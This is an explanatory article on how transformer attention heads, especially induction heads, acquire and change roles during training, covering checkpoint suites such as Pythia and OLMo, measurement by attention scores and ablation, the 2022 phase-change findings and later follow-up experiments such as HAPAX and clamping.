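# How Attention Heads Acquire and Change Their Roles During Training

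## Attention heads, their roles and how training checkpoints reveal them

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is currently processing. Small transformers have a few dozen heads and large ones have thousands. All heads start training with random weights. Those in the same layer also have the same shape and receive the same input, so swapping two of them before the first training step would change only their labels.

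By the end of training, many attention heads have recognisable roles. Some attend almost entirely to the previous word, while others pick up a phrase that occurred earlier in the text and help the model repeat it. Researchers can trace how these roles arose because a few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. A head's role at a given checkpoint is what it does there according to a stated test, so testing the same head at successive checkpoints gives a history of its role. The accuracy of that history depends on the test and on how closely spaced the checkpoints are.

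### What one head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the real text, and training adjusts the model's weights to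 lower it.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head determines where to attend and what to write, and these two operations are separable.

Where a head attends depends on queries and keys. For the token at position $i$, the head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position $j \le i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one.

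What to write depends on values and output. A matrix $W_V$ turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, the head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and a matrix $W_O$ converts the average back into a vector that fits the stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, the QK circuit. Likewise, the value and output matrices affect it only through their product, the OV circuit. Two heads can therefore have the same attention pattern but write completely different things.

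A head's attention weights sum to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text matches. Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes use a particular token as a resting position. The value vector there tends to be small, so a lot of attention moves very little information. Attention weights alone can therefore mislead anyone trying to infer a head's role.

### The main types of head

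Six types recur in research on how heads develop. The examples below treat each word as a single token.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends from each token to the one before it | In "the grey cat", from "cat" to "grey" |
| Duplicate-token head | Attends from a token to its earlier occurrence | In "Lisbon in May, Lisbon", from the second "Lisbon" to the first |
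| Induction head | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it | After "Zadie Brandt arrived late. Zadie", raises the logit of "Brandt" |
| Function vector head | Outputs a compact encoding of the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate | In "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", carries something like "give the opposite" |
| Attention sink head | Puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the content | In "Yesterday the bank raised rates", from "bank", "raised" and "rates" alike to "Yesterday" |
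| Multigram head | Mainly predicts memorised token sequences, contiguous or with gaps | After "United States of", raises "America"; after "keep that in", raises "mind" |

Induction heads and multigram heads both complete sequences. A multigram head uses sequences from the training data stored in its weights, so it can complete a phrase ending in "America" the first time it appears in the prompt. An induction head instead uses the prompt, so it can complete a name that appeared earlier in the text, even if that name never occurred in training.

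Elhage and colleagues analysed the simplest gapped sequence, which they call a skip-trigram. It consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token and the next token. A head stores skip-trigrams in a factored form, with the QK circuit linking the source token to the current one and the OV circuit linking the source token to the next one. Because of this factoring, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

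### The induction circuit, step by step

An induction head depends on a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a function. Given a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], the induction head predicts [B] as the next token. In "Zadie Brandt arrived late. Zadie", [A] is "Zadie" and [B] is "Brandt".

1. At "Brandt", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Zadie" and writes a copy of that token's identity into the stream. The vector at "Brandt" now encodes both the token itself and the token before it, in separate directions that do not blur together.
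2. At the second "Zadie", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the current token.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the record of the preceding token at each position. The key at "Brandt" carries "Zadie", so it matches the query and attention goes there.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Brandt" as the next token.

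Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys. A standard one-layer transformer cannot have induction heads because it lacks this link. Its attention scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, and "Brandt" on its own carries no information about the word before it. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* describes another possible version, in which the earlier head feeds the later head's queries, but this version has to move and manipulate positional information and seems to form less easily.

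The four-step account is nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, on two-layer transformers without MLPs. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention scores with exact previous-token attention, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that deleting the head would cause. A similarly idealised induction head avoided about 65%, and another 10% once it could also match two tokens in a row. Elhage and colleagues also corrected a diagram of their own two-layer model after finding a software bug, and the new version shows two of the model's induction heads drawing on an additional head that attends to the last several tokens.

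An induction head depends on the output of a previous-token head. If the previous-token head stops writing information about the preceding token during training, the induction head can lose its role without any change in its own weights.

### Published checkpoints and their gaps

Tracing a head through training requires the intermediate weights, which most developers do not release. The standard resource is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on text in the same order. Each model has 154 published checkpoints: the untrained weights, ten early checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the final step, 143,000, at about 300 billion. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs, bringing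 five of the sizes to ten random seeds each, so researchers can check whether a head's development recurs across seeds or was an accident of one run.

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers much longer training. It provides models of 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, together with the data, the code and hundreds of checkpoints. OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model, has 64 alternative MLP blocks ("experts") in each layer and sends each token through only eight, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. It was trained on more than 5 trillion tokens.

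The same step number can mean different amounts of training data in different model suites. Step 1,000 is 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia and roughly 4 billion in the original OLMo, so it is safer to compare checkpoints by token count.

A bigger problem is that some models' public checkpoints start too late to show when a head acquired its role. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models of about 1 billion parameters. The first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 2 million tokens for Pythia, 2 billion for the OLMo version in the comparison, and 20 billion for OLMoE. If a head already has a role in OLMoE's first checkpoint, it acquired that role somewhere in the first 20 billion tokens, and further analysis can't narrow that range. Very early checkpoints are also harder to measure, because some attention values in a nearly untrained Pythia are too small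 for half-precision arithmetic. Xu had to use full precision to get meaningful ratios.

Ai2 has since filled the gap in early checkpoints for one newer model. Its release *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* contains a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from a rerun of the first 37,000 training steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 of these checkpoints, reaching about 76 billion tokens. The rerun began from the same initial weights as the official model, but training at this scale is not deterministic, so the two runs are not identical. Following a head from the rerun into the official model therefore requires checking that it has the same role in both.

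Testing every head in every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so studies may test only some of the available checkpoints and can miss changes between them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads and ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 of the 410-million-parameter one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) covers 34 checkpoints of OLMoE between steps 5,000 and 1,200,000, about 36,000 steps apart on average.

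If a head gains and loses a role between two checkpoints, neither checkpoint shows it. A change that took 10 billion tokens looks abrupt if the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. Even Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens. Any event in a head's history can therefore be dated only to an interval between two checkpoints.

### Three kinds of evidence for a role

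The cheapest evidence is the attention pattern. A researcher runs suitable text through a checkpoint and records where the head attends. For induction, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, build a sequence of 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by an exact repeat $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. The induction score is the attention the head places, from each token in the repeat, on the token that came after its earlier occurrence:

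$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1. They use random tokens so that only the repetition makes the right token predictable. In ordinary text, a head might attend to the right word because it is a plausible continuation in general.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the token induction would predict and whose output raises that token's logit. The induction score measures only the attention, so a head with a high score would still fail their definition if its OV circuit did not raise the logit.

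Studies also use different cut-offs for deciding which heads count. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by score. Xu divides a head's attention to the target position by its attention elsewhere and counts the head as part of the induction circuit when the ratio reaches 50. A percentage cut-off would return some "induction heads" even in an untrained model, because some heads always rank highest, whereas a fixed threshold can return none.

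Ablation provides causal evidence of what a head does. The researcher replaces the head's output with something uninformative, such as zero, the head's average output, or its output on a different input, and measures how much worse the model performs. Yin and Steinhardt use the average because a zero can put the rest of the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the drop in performance then reflects that abnormal state as much as the loss of the head's role.

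The result of an ablation also depends on how later heads are treated. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, after which everything downstream recomputes, from a pattern-preserving one, in which later heads keep the attention patterns they had before. In the induction circuit, a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head would leave the induction head attending to the right place, so the previous-token head would look dispensable even though the circuit cannot work without it.

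Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because removing either of two heads that do the same job may do no damage. Xu therefore ablates whole groups of heads and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

No particular attention pattern defines function vector heads, so identifying them requires a causal test. Unlike an ablation, which removes information, this test inserts it. Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving opposites. They then substitute this average for the head's output on prompts whose example answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task. The function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

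The weights themselves provide the remaining evidence, and reading them requires no test text. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits gives a table of how attending to any token changes the logit of any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 that table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. Mostly positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to raise their own logits, which is what copying requires. They are careful to call this strong evidence and not proof, since a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of particular tokens. The method works best in small models without MLPs. (The local learning coefficient, which measures how freely weights can vary without changing the loss, gauges a head's complexity and does not identify its role.)

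### One falling score, three readings

A hypothetical example shows why a single test is rarely enough. Suppose a head has an induction score of 0.05 at step 500, 0.80 at step 2,000 and 0.10 at step 100,000. At Pythia's batch size, these steps correspond to roughly 1 billion, 4 billion and 210 billion tokens. The rise is fairly easy to interpret because, by step 2,000, four-fifths of the head's attention on repeated random text goes to the positions that induction predicts. The fall has at least three possible explanations.

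The head may have lost the role. Perhaps it now attends mostly to the first token and contributes nothing to predicting repeated text. If so, ablating it should worsen those predictions at step 2,000 but not at step 100,000.

The head may instead have kept its induction role and added a second one. Its attention weights sum to one, so attending to a new target leaves less attention for the old one. If the head has also become a duplicate-token head, the test sequence is close to a worst case, because every token in the repeat has a duplicate to attend to. The remaining 0.10 of attention on the induction target could still matter if the OV circuit writes strongly enough. Ablating the head at step 100,000 would then worsen predictions on repeated text as well as whatever the new role helps with.

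Alternatively, the head may still perform induction, but the test no longer detects it. The head might now match by meaning, so that after "the physician" it attends to whatever followed "the doctor" earlier. Random tokens have no meaning to match, so the head would stay at its resting position throughout the test. Running the head on natural text with repeated and paraphrased passages would distinguish this from a real loss of induction.

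The three measurements also don't show how the score changed between them. Pythia has 97 checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 100,000, enough to see whether the score fell gradually, dropped suddenly or recovered for a while.

### Five kinds of developmental change

Researchers describe these histories with several terms that are easy to confuse. Any of the developments below could in principle happen quickly or slowly. When a behaviour and its internal mechanism appear together in a short window of training, researchers usually call this a phase change.

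Heads differentiate when they become different from one another, even if the differences come from random noise and don't improve the model's predictions. To specialize, a head must also come to handle a particular pattern in the data, such as closing brackets in computer code, and the model must predict that pattern better as a result. A growing distance between two heads' weights is therefore evidence that they have differentiated, but not that either has specialized.

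A role change occurs when a single head loses one role and acquires another during training. The invented head would qualify if it stopped doing induction and a separate test at step 100,000 showed that it had a new role, such as acting as an attention sink. If it stopped doing induction and then did nothing measurable, it would have lost a role without acquiring another. Adding a role while still doing induction would not count as a role change either.

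Turnover is a change in which heads carry out a function. Suppose head P performs induction at step 2,000, head Q performs it at step 100,000, and the model continues repeated text equally well at both points. Induction has then turned over from P to Q. P has also changed roles if it became an attention sink in the meantime, but not if it went idle.

Transience means that the mechanism or ability fades from the whole model. If P stops performing induction, no other head takes over, and the model becomes worse at continuing repeated text, then induction was transient. P's score falls the same way under turnover and transience, so telling them apart requires measuring the other heads and the model's overall behaviour.

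## The abrupt appearance of induction heads

Induction heads appear abruptly, usually within the first few billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues reported this in 2022 while studying in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to predict what comes later. They found that the heads and this ability appeared in the same short window. They proposed that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size, though they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

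Later studies have confirmed that induction heads appear suddenly in larger models. The proposal about in-context learning has received less support, partly because researchers use that term for two different abilities.

### What the 2022 study measured

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run each. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half of them without MLPs, and another twelve had the same designs but were trained on a dataset of books. Four more were used in an experiment on architecture. The remaining six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, built at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of it, one every 50 steps. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, mostly at step counts that doubled each time.

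To measure in-context learning, they ran each snapshot on 10,000 texts and subtracted the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th. If a model gained nothing from the extra 450 tokens, the two losses would be about equal. In models with two or more layers, the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The gap widened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 and 3 billion in the small models, and then stayed almost constant.

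They also gave every head two scores on random tokens. The prefix-matching score works like the induction score described earlier, but uses a sequence of 25 tokens repeated four times. The copying score measures how much of the increase in the logits that the head directly raises goes to the token it attends to, on a scale from −1 to 1. High prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window as the gap, and one-layer models developed neither.

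During this window, the ordinary loss curve also showed what Olsson and colleagues call a bump, a short stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or just after. It was the only part of training where the curve was not convex. The overall loss averages over every kind of token, so most new abilities change it too little to see. A visible bump therefore means that predictions changed on a lot of text.

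Losses on individual tokens indicate what changed. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name the passage had already used several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model that has just learned to copy would make this mistake. Olsson and colleagues also tracked losses on 10,000 tokens at once and compressed them into two dimensions. Each model's path through that space turned sharply in the window, again except for the one-layer models.

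### From coincidence to cause

These measurements show that several things happened together. To conclude that induction heads caused the gain in in-context learning, one has to accept a longer argument:

1. In-context learning improves sharply in a short window and hardly at all afterwards.
2. Induction heads form in that window.
3. No outside factor, such as the training schedule, produces both changes.
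4. Altering when induction heads can form also alters when in-context learning improves.
5. Removing the heads removes most of the gain.
6. What holds in small models also holds in large ones.

The coincidence is well documented, at least in the small models, whose snapshots are close together. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that lined up with the window, and the models trained on books went through the same development. However, the learning rate of the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window, and this weakens the check on the schedule. But the one-layer models followed the same schedule and showed no bump, so the schedule alone can't be enough to cause it.

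A shared internal cause is harder to exclude. The window might be when heads in later layers first learn to use the outputs of heads in earlier ones. Other mechanisms that need two layers would then appear alongside induction heads and could account for some of the gain. Comparing one-layer models with deeper ones can't separate their effects, since a one-layer model lacks all of these mechanisms.

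Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns in training, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example "Zadie Brandt arrived late. Zadie", the key at "Brandt" can now contain part of the key for "Zadie" without a previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than unmodified two-layer models.

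This is a real intervention, and the result matches the prediction. Some doubt remains, because blended keys would help any mechanism that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but accept that bigger models may also use other mechanisms.

Their strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations in the small models. In models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They also measured how the loss on each of the 10,000 tokens changed across the window and compared this with the effect of deleting each head. The effect of deleting an induction head largely resembled the reverse of the change across the window.

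There were exceptions. One six-layer model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, yet deleting it also seemed to undo the phase change. In another model, deleting one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from what was expected. More surprisingly, deleting most of the other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this damages the model's ordinary predictions and leaves more errors for the context to correct. A model's score can therefore rise because its predictions at position 50 get worse.

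### How the evidence weakens with size

Ablation is easiest to interpret in models without MLPs, where the logits are close to the sum of each head's contribution. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so deleting one head may disrupt the MLP even if that head carried nothing relevant. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

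| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for extending the findings from small models to large ones rests mainly on resemblance. All the models with at least two layers formed induction heads, and all ended with a gap of about 0.4 nats, whether they had two layers or 13 billion parameters. This could be a sign of a common mechanism, but it could also mean that the score, which measures this gap, misses much of what large models do with context. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, and subtracting the loss at token 50 removes it.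 The loss at token 50 also keeps falling during training, so a constant gap doesn't imply that the same heads keep producing it.

### Heads that do more than copy

Olsson and colleagues describe two induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy literally. This matters because literal copying seems too narrow an ability to explain most in-context learning. One head attended from each word of a translation to the word that should come next in the other language. The other worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number encodes a combination of categories (a month with a fruit, a colour with an animal). It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads passed the test on random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94, so they count as induction heads under the study's definition.

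*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, points out that the term "induction head" is defined in two ways. It can mean a mechanism, the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model, or a behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head deep in a large model can show the behaviour without using that mechanism.

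The essay also suggests that some heads perform complicated functions on natural text and perform induction only on random tokens, which contain nothing else for them to respond to. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads with high induction scores mainly supply information to later heads, which help the model identify who received something in a sentence. The discussion below the essay describes other heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. Olsson and colleagues note in their appendix that full-scale models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that attend to the correct token but lower its logit.

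The test on random tokens is therefore a good way to determine when a head becomes able to do induction, but it is much less informative about what the head contributes to predicting ordinary text.

### What "phase change" means

Olsson and colleagues called the window a phase change because the behaviour and its mechanism appeared together during it, and they tentatively compared it to ice melting. The window is short only relative to the whole of training. In the small models it lasted around 2,000 steps, each of which updated the weights.

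The term "phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics, where a small change in a quantity such as temperature moves a system's lowest-energy state from one configuration to another. An S-shaped curve is not enough to show that this kind of transition occurred, and the 2022 study did not test for one.

Even in the looser sense, people often use the phrase for three claims that need separate evidence: that a score jumps, that the underlying weights jump, and that one event explains all the other changes in the same window of training.

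A score can jump while the weights change smoothly, because softmax turns raw attention scores into weights in a very uneven way. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions, and the raw score of the correct one exceeds all the others by $s$. Its share of the attention is

$$A = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+99}$$

This gives 7% at $s=2$, 36% at $s=4$, 80% at $s=6$ and 97% at $s=8$. Even if $s$ grew at a constant rate, the prefix-matching score would stay near zero for a while, then rise sharply and level off.

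Measurements inside real heads also show change before the jump. Xu followed the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B and estimated how many independent directions its output used across 2,000 test sequences. The estimate rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head's attention to the induction target was still only four times its attention elsewhere, far below Xu's threshold of 50. The head, or the input it received, had therefore changed substantially before the head could do induction. In a model reduced to 19 parameters, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) links the drop in loss to the growth of three of them.

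One way to examine the weights directly is to plot a behaviour against how far they have moved instead of the number of training steps. If a jump came only from the weights moving faster for a while, it should look more gradual on this axis. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) includes such plots for BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words.

The claim about a single event covers much more than when induction heads appear. Some changes clearly fall outside the window. Attention sinks spread much later in two of the three models Xu studied, and function vector heads emerge around step 16,000 in Pythia, compared with step 1,000 for induction heads. It is harder to determine whether the changes inside the window have one cause, and doing so requires interfering with training.

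### How gradual growth can look sudden

How abrupt a change looks depends on whether training tokens are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. If a score rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over 300 billion tokens, nine-tenths of the rise falls in the last tenfold stretch of a logarithmic axis, so steady growth looks like a sudden late increase. Early changes look more gradual on a logarithmic axis. The interval from 1 to 3 billion tokens fills about 9% of a logarithmic axis covering Pythia's checkpoints but less than 1% of a linear one, so the appearance of induction heads looks more sudden on a linear axis.

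Thresholds in a metric can also create jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a benchmark that measures only how often a model's continuous underlying score $Z$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. As $Z$ improves steadily, the benchmark result stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives the example of a correct token that climbs from 50,257th to second place in a model's ranking while the model's accuracy on that token stays at zero. In the paper's data, accuracy on repeated sequences improved slightly later than the average rank did.

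Thresholds can't explain the 2022 result, however, because both the loss gap and the prefix-matching score are continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) studies other abilities and still finds a tipping point after replacing accuracy on multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

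Sparse checkpoints are a more serious problem for the large models. Most of the full-scale models in the 2022 study have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. With so few snapshots, two separate increases would easily seem simultaneous. Xu's main series for Pythia 1B has a similar gap, from 1.07 to 6.3 billion tokens, and Xu dates the induction circuit to the later point. But Xu's separate calibration used the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where at least one head had already reached a ratio of 125. Xu also describes a "sharp" rise of attention sinks in OLMo 1B between checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training.

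Newer studies with more closely spaced checkpoints confirm the sudden rise. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens. Prefix matching, copying and the models' predictions of repeated text all changed abruptly at around the same time. They extended the analysis to existing models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the amount of text per update significantly affected the timing, but model size did not. They also found that when fewer passages contained repeated word pairs, the heads started to form at about the same point but their scores rose more slowly.

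*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia recipe and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens. Early in training, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the model's 128 heads rose sharply past 80%, and many later declined. Two of the ten highest-scoring heads suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, so this attention-based score overstated how many heads perform induction.

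### The in-context learning score mostly measures copying

For many researchers, in-context learning means few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several worked examples of a task and the model solves a new one. Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but chose the loss gap as a more general measure. They expected it to correlate with few-shot learning on average.

Yin and Steinhardt tested that expectation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the loss gap and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the loss gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the loss gap no more than removing random heads did.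 This fits poorly with the 2022 ablations, but the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt used only models with MLPs and did not remove any head that ranked highly on both scores.

But there is also causal evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison. One task was to recognise sequences such as "X H X H" after ten examples. When they removed the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, Llama's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, close to guessing. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. When they instead kept the heads and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one,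 accuracy still dropped to 65.3%.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. When they spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did little more damage than removing random heads. This is a good objection to treating induction heads as the general mechanism behind few-shot learning. It is less convincing for the letter patterns, which are close to pure matching and which they did not test. The importance of induction heads probably depends on how much of a task the model can solve by matching and copying.

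Şahin and colleagues changed the training loss to test whether a model needs induction heads earlier in training as a step towards other abilities, which ablating a finished model can't show. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already present in the text, since an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control that ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying accuracy came from which tokens were excluded.

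The phase change disappeared under HAPAX. Only one HAPAX head passed 80% on prefix matching, and it took 1,800 steps to form. The gap between early and late loss, which improved suddenly in the ordinary model, got worse under HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the gap using only tokens that induction could not predict. On those tokens the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. This is strong evidence that the sudden improvement reported in 2022 was mostly an improvement in copying.

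The HAPAX model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the examples could not contain the correct answer, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at similar points in training, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Accuracy was low throughout, however, and harder forms of few-shot learning may develop differently. HAPAX also weakened induction without eliminating it. The experiment therefore shows that few-shot learning can develop without the phase change, but not that induction heads contribute nothing to it.

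The opposite intervention has not supported the original proposal either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, keeping total compute fixed. This increased induction activity and spread it across more heads, but few-shot results barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3% on standard benchmarks, against 24.2% for natural text alone. Removing the strongest induction heads caused the largest relative drop in performance in the models trained only on natural text, so the models given repeated sequences depended less on their induction activity.

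## What makes an induction head form, and when

An induction head can appear suddenly because its parts improve predictions only when they work together. Each part may be able to learn smoothly, but it gets little training signal until the others have begun to work. Two studies examined this explanation in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. The timing also depends on the training text and on how much of it the model processes per update. Researchers have measured both effects in language models.

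### How smooth growth produces a sudden gain

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the idea with a model that has nothing to do with language. It learns three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product has to match a target product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for $a$ contains $b$ and $c$ as factors, so $a$ hardly changes while they are close to zero. The same is true for $b$ and $c$.

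The effect is already visible if each vector is a single number with a target of 1. The loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and training with very small steps changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5 and only another 1.4 to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.38 in the first stretch and from 0.38 to 0.04 in the second. If $b$ and $c$ instead equal 1 from the start, $a$ grows at the rate $1-a$ and reaches 0.9 in 2.2 units. The loss then falls fastest at the beginning, with no plateau.

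Singh and colleagues found that, with full vectors, the loss still plateaued and then dropped when they fixed one vector at its final value, but followed a smooth exponential curve when they fixed two. This suggests that researchers could analyze a real circuit by fixing some of its computations at their ideal values, training the rest, and looking at the loss curve. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, at least two of the remaining computations probably depend on each other.

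### Fixing parts of the circuit throughout training

Singh and colleagues applied this method, which they call clamping, to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture matching one of the first two. The model had to give the label that followed the matching picture. There were 50 characters and five labels, assigned at random in every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character did not help. During the plateau, the model divided its prediction between the two labels in the sequence and was right about half the time. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

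They clamped activations instead of fixing weights because the second layer has to learn which directions in the residual stream the first layer writes to, and those directions depend on the random starting weights. When they imported a trained first layer from another network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same weights. Results from fixing the weights would therefore partly reflect how well the two layers happened to fit together.

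To keep the circuit simple, they used a network with only one active head in the second layer.

| Clamped from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| The attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Plateau and drop, much as in normal training |
| The previous-token head's whole job | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
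| Copying the attended label to the output | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
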